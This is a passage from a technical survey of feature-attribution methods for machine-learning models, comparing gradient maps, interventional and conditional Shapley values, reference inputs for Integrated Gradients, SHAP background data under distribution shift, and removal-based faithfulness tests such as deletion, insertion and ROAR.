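$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the logits doesn't change any probability, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. The training loss doesn't change either. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla S_i$ to $\nabla S_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

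For example, suppose a two-class network has logits $S_A = x_1$ and $S_B = 0$. Adding $g = 10x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient of $S_A$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 10)$. A gradient map for class A then ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_2$ has no effect on the probability of A for any input. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all commonly use logits, so this matters for many published maps. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits, or of the loss, removes $g$.

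But the loss gradient can also change greatly when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its gradient can change by up to 10.

Given this freedom, it is puzzling that logit gradients usually show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also serve as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient shows how to make an image more typical of its class. To test this, they trained one network on CIFAR-100 with a loss term that improved this implicit model and another with a term that made it worse. The first network's gradients were better for finding pixels that can be replaced without hurting accuracy, even though that network classified fewer images correctly (72.2%, against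 74.9% for the second and 78.0% for an ordinary network).

More surprisingly, the first network's gradients also did this for the ordinary network, and did it better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This is decent evidence that logit gradients contain much information about images in general, and less about the particular network than people assume. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using these gradients for interpretation when there is an alternative.

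### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

SHAP doesn't use gradients, but it has to fill in the features that it leaves out of a subset $T$, and there are two main ways to do so. The interventional version draws them from the background data without regard to the features in $T$. The conditional version draws them only from inputs that match $x$ on the features in $T$:

$$v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\big]$$

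Take the income model with $c = 4$, so $f(x) = 5x_1 - 4x_2$, and an ordinary applicant at $(1, 1)$. If only $x_1$ is known, the interventional version averages $5 - 4X_2$ over all applicants, which gives 5 because $X_2$ has mean zero. The conditional version uses the fact that $x_2$ is 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1, and gives $5 - 4 = 1$. The other entries follow in the same way, with the training data as background throughout:

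| Known features | Interventional, at (1, 1) | Conditional, at (1, 1) | Interventional, at (1, 0) | Conditional, at (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$A_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

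and likewise for $x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ the interventional values are $A_1 = \tfrac12(5) + \tfrac12(1 + 4) = 5$ and $A_2 = \tfrac12(-4) + \tfrac12(1 - 5) = -4$. The conditional values are both $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.5$.

The shifted input $(1, 0)$ represents an applicant whose declared income the tax office doesn't confirm. At this point, the interventional values are $\tfrac12(5) + \tfrac12(5) = 5$ and $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(5 - 5) = 0$. The conditional values are $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(5) = 3$ and $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(5 - 1) = 2$.

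### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional averages are the right definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output and that one input can be changed without changing the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. This argument assumes only that the program computes its output from its inputs, so it needs no theory of how inputs such as income and tax records influence each other in the real world.

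Their example is essentially the model with $c = 0$, which outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, the interventional values are $(1, 0)$, but the conditional values are $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the unused $x_2$ gets half the credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect with health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model without body mass index as an input to predict death within five years. Conditional values still attributed part of its predictions to body mass index, which is correlated with waist size and other inputs.

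Chen and colleagues also tested both versions on a model of loan defaults. They reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly the change from resetting feature $i$. It does show that the interventional version is the one to use if an applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to.

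Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the case for conditional values. All the models $f_c$ give the same output for every real applicant, so Frye and colleagues see no reason to explain them differently. Conditional values at $(1, 1)$ are $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every $c$, while interventional values are $(1+c, -c)$. Interventional values also require running the model on spliced inputs, where nobody trained it and its outputs may be nonsense. (Anyone who controls a model's behaviour on such unfamiliar inputs can make explanations that rest on them misleading.)

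They also argue that, for a model that has learned the true probabilities, conditional values measure how well each feature predicts the label. They checked this on data from a survey of drug use, using a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results matched the conditional values of the original forest.

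Conditional values are useful when the model is just a tool for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes in data from leukaemia patients. With a sparse linear model, they found more of the 40 genes using conditional values than using interventional values, because such a model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. But they had similar success with interventional values when they switched to a type of linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes.

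Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, because the two versions measure different things. For the income model, $(5, -4)$ correctly describes $f_4$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ how much each column reveals. The second pair doesn't depend on $c$, so it cannot show which of the models the lender is using.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third answer, which is to set features actively, as Janzing and colleagues do, but let the effects spread through the real causal relations between features. If declared income determined confirmed income, setting $x_1 = 1$ would also make $x_2 = 1$, while setting $x_2$ would not change $x_1$. The values of knowing $x_1$, $x_2$ and both would be 1, −4 and 1, and the attributions at $(1, 1)$ would be $(3, -2)$. If the two columns only shared a common cause, the attributions would again be $(5, -4)$.

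The dispute has not led to a common standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, default to the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it computes. This is good advice because a reader who sees only "SHAP values" can't tell whether a high score means the model uses a feature.

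It is less clear that the choice of Shapley version helps the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58%, but the odds of a correct answer barely changed (an odds ratio of 0.99, with a standard error of 0.19).

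### What happens to each version under shift

The models $f_c$ differ only when the two incomes do, so an input such as $(1, 0)$ is where the choice of $c$ starts to matter:

| Model | Gradient | Interventional, at (1, 1) | Conditional, at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Interventional, at (1, 0) | Conditional, at (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $c = -\tfrac12$ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) |
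| $c = 0$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $c = 4$ | (5, −4) | (5, −4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | (5, 0) | (3, 2) |

Before the shift, only the interventional values indicate how the output could change. With $c = 4$, confirmed income contributes −4 at $(1, 1)$, so the output will jump from 1 to 5 if confirmed income drops to average. The conditional values are identical for the three models, even though the models' outputs will differ by a factor of ten after the shift.

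I wouldn't rely heavily on this for nonlinear models. An interventional value averages over splices of $x$ with background data, and a new scanner or a recession won't change inputs in the way that random splicing does. The warning is useful only to the extent that the splices resemble the shift that actually happens.

After the shift, conditional values depend on $c$ because they must add up to an output that depends on $c$. With $c = 4$, the score of declared income rises from 0.5 to 3, although neither the declared income nor its weight has changed. The score rises because $x_1 = 1$ no longer comes with $x_2 = 1$, and the conditional version assigns part of the resulting unexpected difference in output to each column. This rise could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

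This can be an advantage when the question is why an input is unusual. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features. In 99% of them, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that detects outliers, and it separated the two groups perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest, while conditional ones were wrong far less often.

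A splice that takes some features from a "0" point and others from a "1" point is an outlier, so the forest was right to flag it. The interventional values probably went wrong because replacing features at random creates new mismatches, which spreads the credit beyond the five features that caused the original mismatch. Frye and colleagues instead attribute the error to uncontrolled model behaviour on spliced inputs.

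Conditional values have a more basic difficulty with shifted inputs, which does not appear with only two features. If the lender's data had a third column, $x_3$, the calculation at $(1, 0, x_3)$ would need the average output for applicants with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the training data contain none. Software has to estimate that average with a fitted model of the data, so conditional values replace extrapolation by the lender's model with extrapolation by the fitted model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data even without shift. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions of Shapley values have serious problems, because conditional values need a model of how the features are related and the other version needs the explained model's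 outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

### Do these explanations show what the model has learned?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that explanations which rest on unfamiliar inputs give people the wrong kind of information. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation by feature importance compares the model's output on an input with its output on versions that have some features replaced.
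2. These versions are usually unlike the training data.
3. The model had no data from which to learn its outputs on them, so those outputs depend heavily on its design, its random initial weights and its training settings.
4. The explanation therefore depends on these things too.
5. People expect an explanation to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.

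They conclude that such explanations are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

Their illustration is BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the outputs. The mask never appears in the training data for this task, but its output enters every explanation. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 95% chance of being positive. If the mask happens to get 50%, the word's importance is 0.45, and if the mask gets 90%, it is only 0.05. (BERT's original training did involve filling in masked words, so the output for a mask is not pure chance. Hase and colleagues count only the data for the task at hand.)

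In the income example, the first four premises hold exactly for interventional values. Two lenders train on identical data from starting weights of $(0, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$, and get explanations of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(5, -4)$ for the same applicant solely because their starting weights differ. Whether the second premise holds in general depends on the method, because exact conditional values for an ordinary input never use unfamiliar inputs.

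Other researchers had already complained that when removing a feature lowers a model's confidence, one can't tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that this isn't ambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed that model's output. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. An explanation that describes how the trained model responds to an odd input can still be faithful to it.

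This is why they need the fifth premise, and I think it is the crux. They suggest it as a description of what a typical person expects and offer no survey to support it. It is plausible for a regulator who asks what a lender's model learned from past applicants. It seems wrong for an engineer who has to decide whether the model is safe to use when the two incomes disagree. The output at $(1, 0)$ is $1 + c$, so the engineer needs to know $c$, whether it came from the data or from the starting weights. Under distribution shift, accidents of training become part of how the model treats real people. (Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to include inputs with replaced features in training, though they say it can't guarantee to remove the influence of the random seed.)

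*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses data from online courses to compare five networks per course that differ only in their random seed. Feature importance varied a lot between the networks, and much less when only the seed of the explanation method changed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed and varies the type of model, and also finds that attributions disagree between models with equivalent predictions.

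These results fit the fourth premise, but they don't show that unfamiliar inputs are the cause. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that popular SHAP estimators sample at random, so their values can differ between runs even for the same model and input, and that retrained models may also differ in their actual behaviour. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

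One way to isolate the effect would be to compute conditional and interventional Shapley values for retrained models whose outputs agree on ordinary data. The exact conditional values would also agree, so any disagreement between the exact interventional values would come from the models' behaviour outside the data distribution. Using estimates would make the comparison less precise, because conditional estimates depend on a fitted model of the data and both kinds usually involve random sampling.

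## Reference inputs and background data that no longer fit

Attributions can change even when the model and input stay the same, because many methods compare the input with something else, such as a reference input in Integrated Gradients or background data in SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sums up the choice of comparison as "Compared to what?" After a distribution shift, the old comparison may no longer suit the user's question, or it may have changed unnoticed.

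### Two networks with the same outputs

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with every pixel value shifted by −1, so that the values run from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift, so both networks give the same output for every digit.

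For example, the one-feature model $f_1(x) = 2x$ gives $f_1(3) = 6$. If we add 10 to every input, the model $f_2(x) = 2x - 20$ gives the same output, $f_2(13) = 6$.

| Method | First model, input 3 | Second model, input 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference stays at 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference moves from 0 to 10 | 6 | 6 |

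The 26 from Integrated Gradients is correct, since $f_2(13) - f_2(0) = 6 - (-20) = 26$. But 0 on the new scale corresponds to −10 on the old one, so the baseline is different.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two MNIST networks that make the same predictions but use different pixel scales. The first takes values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the second takes values from −1 (black) to 0 (white). Because white is zero in the second network, gradient times input assigns no attribution to the white strokes there, only to the background around them. Gradient maps were the same for both networks, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gave different results. Integrated Gradients gave the same result for both when its reference was an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifts with the pixel scale.

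This fix fails if the constant differs from pixel to pixel. When the team added a checkerboard to every image and had the second network cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the maps, since a uniformly dark reference doesn't contain the pattern. They could even choose a map in advance. To make gradient times input equal a target $t$ for one image $x$, one adds

$$m = \frac{t}{\partial f_1 / \partial x} - x$$

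to all images. In the one-feature model, a target of −4 requires $m = -5$, because $2 \times (3 - 5) = -4$. With a drawing of a cat as the target, and changes limited to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible, several methods produced maps of a digit that visibly showed a cat.

In most real shifts, the model stays fixed. If the original model receives 13 instead of 3, its output is 26, and the correct attribution relative to a reference of zero is also 26. The experiment is closer to what happens when a hospital's new scanner stores pixel values on a different scale and software compensates for the change. The reference input then has to go through the same conversion.

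### Should every method satisfy input invariance?

Kindermans and colleagues call their requirement input invariance: a saliency method should mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. For a constant shift, if $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$, then the attributions should satisfy

$$E(f_2, x + m) = E(f_1, x)$$

The best argument for this is that units are arbitrary. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* states a broader requirement, affine scale invariance, which says that changing a feature's unit or zero point must not change its attribution, provided the reference is converted too. Suppose a model's output rises by 1.8 per degree Celsius, the input is 20°C and the reference is 0°C. Integrated Gradients gives $1.8 \times 20 = 36$. In Fahrenheit the slope is 1, the input is 68 and the reference is 32, which gives 36 again. Gradient times input changes from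 36 in Celsius to 68 in Fahrenheit.

The plain gradient changes from 1.8 to 1, so it fails this broader test, although it passes the one for constant shifts. In a table whose columns have different units, rescaling one column can therefore change which column the gradient ranks first. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses affine scale invariance, along with a symmetry condition, to single out Integrated Gradients within a class of similar methods.

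Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no saliency map can, in general, both depend only on the model's local slope and account for the full output. Their example is a function with slopes $(1, 3)$ when both features are below 1 and $(3, 1)$ when both are above. With reference $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The ranking of the two features reverses, although the model responds to small changes in the same way at both points. The reversal correctly describes the path from the reference, but it would be a false alarm to someone interested in the local slope.

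Input invariance, which they treat as a stronger form of dependence on the local slope, would conflict with accounting for the output only if "mirroring sensitivity" meant reporting that slope. The constant-shift test doesn't require this. Integrated Gradients passes the test when the reference shifts with the input, and its attributions still add up to the full difference in output between the two.

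Their own method also reports the contribution of the network's biases. For the second one-feature model, it splits the output of 6 into 26 from the input and −20 from the bias. Gradient times input gives only the 26. The gradient passes because it ignores the bias.

Input invariance is thus a reasonable requirement for a complete procedure, including the rule for choosing the reference, but not for a formula with a fixed reference value. Passing it also proves little, because a map that is the same for every image passes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) found that some existing methods do not depend on the model or on the process that generated the data.

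### An old or a new background for SHAP

In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is just $w(x - \mu)$, its weight times its distance from the background mean. Take a lender's model with a weight of 0.5 on income in thousands, no other features, and an applicant who earns 60:

| Mean income in the background | Average output | SHAP value of income | Applicant's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
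| 50 | 25 | +5 | 30 |
| 70 | 35 | −5 | 30 |

If the mean was 50 in the training data and is 70 among this year's applicants, updating the background turns income from a point in the applicant's favour into a point against. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The two values differ by the contribution of the shift itself:

$$\underbrace{w(x - \mu_{\text{old}})}_{+5} = \underbrace{w(x - \mu_{\text{new}})}_{-5} + \underbrace{w(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})}_{+10}$$

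The old background is right for explaining why the model scores this applicant above the people in its training data. It is also right for comparing explanations from different years, because a moving background would change them even for an applicant whose details stay the same. The new background is right if the lender has a limited amount to lend and the applicant wants to know why others did better this year. (If the country has merely changed its currency and the lender has adjusted the model, keeping the old figures in the background is simply a mistake.)

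Several papers agree that the choice of background data should depend on the question being asked. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that users should deliberately choose references to fit a particular contrast, and notes that a feature's attributions can have opposite signs for different references. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes different reference distributions as right for different questions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* adds that the average output may not belong to any realistic case, so perhaps nobody would ask why a prediction differs from it.

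A rejected applicant, for example, may care most about how they differ from approved applicants. If approved applicants earn 80 on average, the SHAP value is −10. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes a similar choice for network traffic by using only harmless training records as the background, so the attributions show how an attack differs from those records.

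Switching to a new background carries another risk when the model is nonlinear. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters while the training data and the full data are aligned, but that a reference that has shifted away from the training distribution is dangerous. A new background has shifted in this way, so SHAP runs the model on more combinations of values unlike its training data. But if the applicants have shifted too, the old background also produces unusual combinations.

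### Updating the background as data arrive

A stale background also distorts overall feature importance, which people often measure by the average size of the SHAP values. If this year's incomes are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 10, the average size of income's SHAP values is about 4 with a background mean of 70 and about 10 with a background mean of 50. The old background therefore makes income look two and a half times as important, although the model hasn't changed. A larger sample of old data wouldn't help, because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out, the background determines which distribution the software approximates.

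One remedy is a reference that gradually forgets. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, use a moving average of the inputs:

$$\bar{x}_t = \beta x_t + (1 - \beta)\,\bar{x}_{t-1}$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.001$, old data lose half their weight after about 693 new inputs. If mean income suddenly rises from 50 to 70, the reference will reach about 60 after those 693 inputs, and the applicant's attribution will have fallen from +5 to 0. It will eventually approach −5. *iSAGE* (2023), a method for measuring a model's overall feature importance on a data stream, instead keeps a fixed number of past observations and replaces a random one whenever a new one arrives. If it stores 1,000 observations, about 37% of the original ones remain after 1,000 arrivals.

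Recomputing every attribution after each update takes a lot of computation. Haug and colleagues use the fact that SHAP values add up to the output minus the reference output. This difference can be computed without SHAP values, and if it changes, at least one attribution must have changed. They monitored it for groups of similar inputs in four data streams and avoided between 56% and 96% of recalculations on average, with small errors in the attributions. The check can miss changes that cancel out, such as a move from $(5, -3)$ to $(-3, 5)$.

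It is less clear that updating makes attributions more faithful. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) compared a static background with a sliding window of recent borrowers, using lending data for 2015 to 2024 that seem to be at least partly simulated. The sliding window gave the most consistent gains in stability from year to year. But the models were retrained every year, so some changes in the attributions should have reflected real changes in the models. A sliding window also removes the effect of a moving mean by construction. In the income example, the average size of the attributions stays at about 4 as long as the spread of incomes stays the same. The results are therefore evidence of stability, but John reports no test of faithfulness.

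A background can also be specific to each input. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) builds one for each anomaly from similar records. This probably avoids many unrealistic combinations, but the SHAP values of different anomalies aren't directly comparable because their backgrounds differ.

### Reference images when brightness or framing changes

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, so a pixel that matches the reference gets no credit. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls this baseline blindness and notes that a black reference causes it in dark regions. The lungs are dark in an ordinary X-ray because they contain air. In the inverted X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department, air is white and bone is dark, so a black reference would hide bone instead of lung.

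If a new scanner makes every pixel brighter by 0.2, each pixel's difference from a black reference increases by 0.2. The same happens if the reference is an average image from the old scanner. A blurred copy of the input avoids this because the blur brightens by the same amount, leaving $x - \text{blur}(x)$ unchanged. However, blurring barely changes smooth areas, so attributions miss them. If the whole image is already blurry, it is nearly identical to its reference, and there is almost no difference to attribute.

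Changes in framing raise a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) studied networks whose predictions stay the same when the image moves. A faithful map should move with the image, and they proved that common methods guarantee this if the movement leaves the reference unchanged. A black reference image meets this condition, but a photograph generally doesn't. Gradient SHAP, which uses random references, failed their test on pictures of clothing. A suitable reference doesn't guarantee faithful maps for ordinary networks, because the maps followed the image much less reliably when movement left the predictions only approximately unchanged.

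Tests on ordinary photographs do not reveal a best reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three on 500 ImageNet images, using a faithfulness score for which higher is better:

| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG, a variant | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
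| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The best reference differs by method and by network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve references with its own method. Replacing a zero image with uniform noise raised one score from 0.591 to 0.618 for one network and lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 for another.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, warn that references far from the data give unreliable attributions. They propose searching for a suitable reference on the model's decision boundary, where neither class scores higher, but tested this only on synthetic data. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues against choosing references by the model's output, because an object detector's outputs include box coordinates, and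 no coordinates are neutral. It says the choice should depend on the user's needs.

As *FRInGe* (2026) describes it, expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many references, typically drawn from the data distribution, instead of relying on a single image. For a linear model this again gives $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so images from the training hospital can become outdated just like old incomes. At a hospital with brighter X-rays, part of every map would reflect the difference between scanners. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* replaces the background images with random noise, which needs no data and can't go out of date, but doesn't resemble an X-ray from any hospital.

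Switching to background images from the new hospital removes the scanner difference, but it can introduce a difference in pneumonia rates. Suppose a feature with weight 1 equals 1 in patients with pneumonia and 0 in everyone else. With the pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues reported, its attribution in a patient with pneumonia is $1 - 0.342 = 0.66$ against a Mount Sinai background and $1 - 0.012 = 0.99$ against an NIH background. A background of X-rays without pneumonia from the patient's own hospital would give 1 at both hospitals, but someone first has to identify those X-rays.

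## Removal tests and the second shift they cause

Removal tests are the usual way to estimate faithfulness. If a saliency map marks the pixels that drive a model's diagnosis of pneumonia, the predicted probability of pneumonia should fall quickly when those pixels are removed. But a network needs a value for every pixel, so removing one means replacing it with something else, such as grey or black. The resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data, a problem that also affects many of the methods these tests are used to evaluate.

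### Insertion, deletion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores for images. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the network predicts for the intact image. For the deletion score, one removes the pixels in $K$ equal steps, starting with the highest-ranked, runs the network after each step and averages the probabilities. For the insertion score, one starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the original pixels back in the same order:

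$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} p(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} p(x_{+k})$$

Let $x_{-k}$ be the image after $k$ steps of deletion and $x_{+k}$ the image after $k$ steps of insertion. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Most studies continue until every pixel has changed, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of pixels, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

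For text, researchers often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which check a few fixed amounts instead of the whole curve. Let $R$ be the set of highest-ranked words, $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without them and $x_R$ the text with only them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use these definitions:

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R})\big), \qquad \text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x_R)\big)$$

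They average each score over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For example, suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a review is positive. If it is 30% sure without the top-ranked words and 80% sure with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9. Higher is better for both. (Hase and colleagues define sufficiency as the plain difference $p(x) - p(x_R)$, so lower is better in their tables.)

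### Lost evidence or a strange input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much harm the replacement itself can do. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs gets 76.68% of intact test images right, but only 0.5% of the modified ones. Networks that they trained on modified photographs got 63.53% right. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because its training data contained no such images. Lost information seems to explain only about 13 of the 76 points. (This split is approximate, since the retrained networks may use information that the original one ignored.)

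Replacing pixels can also create evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first pixels inserted on a plain canvas form an oval, a classifier may take it for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replace the pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

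When the inputs have already shifted, removing features adds a second shift. Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces noisier X-rays and the deletion scores get worse. The maps may have become less faithful, or the network may be reacting differently to the flat grey patches, which stand out more against a noisy background than against a smooth one. Hase and colleagues are right that replacing the features changed this particular model's output, but that doesn't help to decide whether the ranking of the features has got worse.

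The replacement can easily affect scores more than the choice of attribution method does. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) scored 14 methods and a map of random numbers on 15 combinations of dataset and network, including one dataset of chest X-rays. The random map's average deletion score was 0.302, better than eight of the 14 methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.310. This is probably because removing scattered pixels disrupts the whole image, while following a coarse map removes one block at a time and leaves the rest intact.

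*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and insertion from a blank one. This is a good reason to look at the first few steps of deletion, but a full deletion test also ends at a blank image. In Nieradzik and colleagues' experiments, the random map ranked last, as it should, in only two of the 15 cases by deletion, compared with 11 by insertion into a black image and 12 by insertion into a blurred one.

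### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the modified training images and measure their accuracy on the modified test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

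The new networks were trained on images with grey gaps, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information. By this test, gradient maps and Integrated Gradients were no better than random. Two methods did much better. Both compute gradient-type maps for many noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squares of those maps and the other takes their variance.

ROAR takes a lot of compute because it requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, which makes 450 training runs per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five levels and three repeats, and had to leave out ImageNet because it would have needed 120 training runs.

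A bigger problem is that ROAR measures which features contain information, and the original model may use different ones. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration illustrates this. They fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 features, of which four contained a signal and all contained the same noise. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining as they replaced these 12, but with retraining it held up until they started replacing the four signal features. They take this as a success for ROAR.

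But the 12 features were probably useful to the original model. In a simpler case, let $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is the noise. The best model outputs $x_1 - x_2$, so a faithful attribution should give $x_2$ credit for cancelling the noise, even though $x_2$ contains no signal. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four signal features with each other, so ROAR gives the other 12 no credit.

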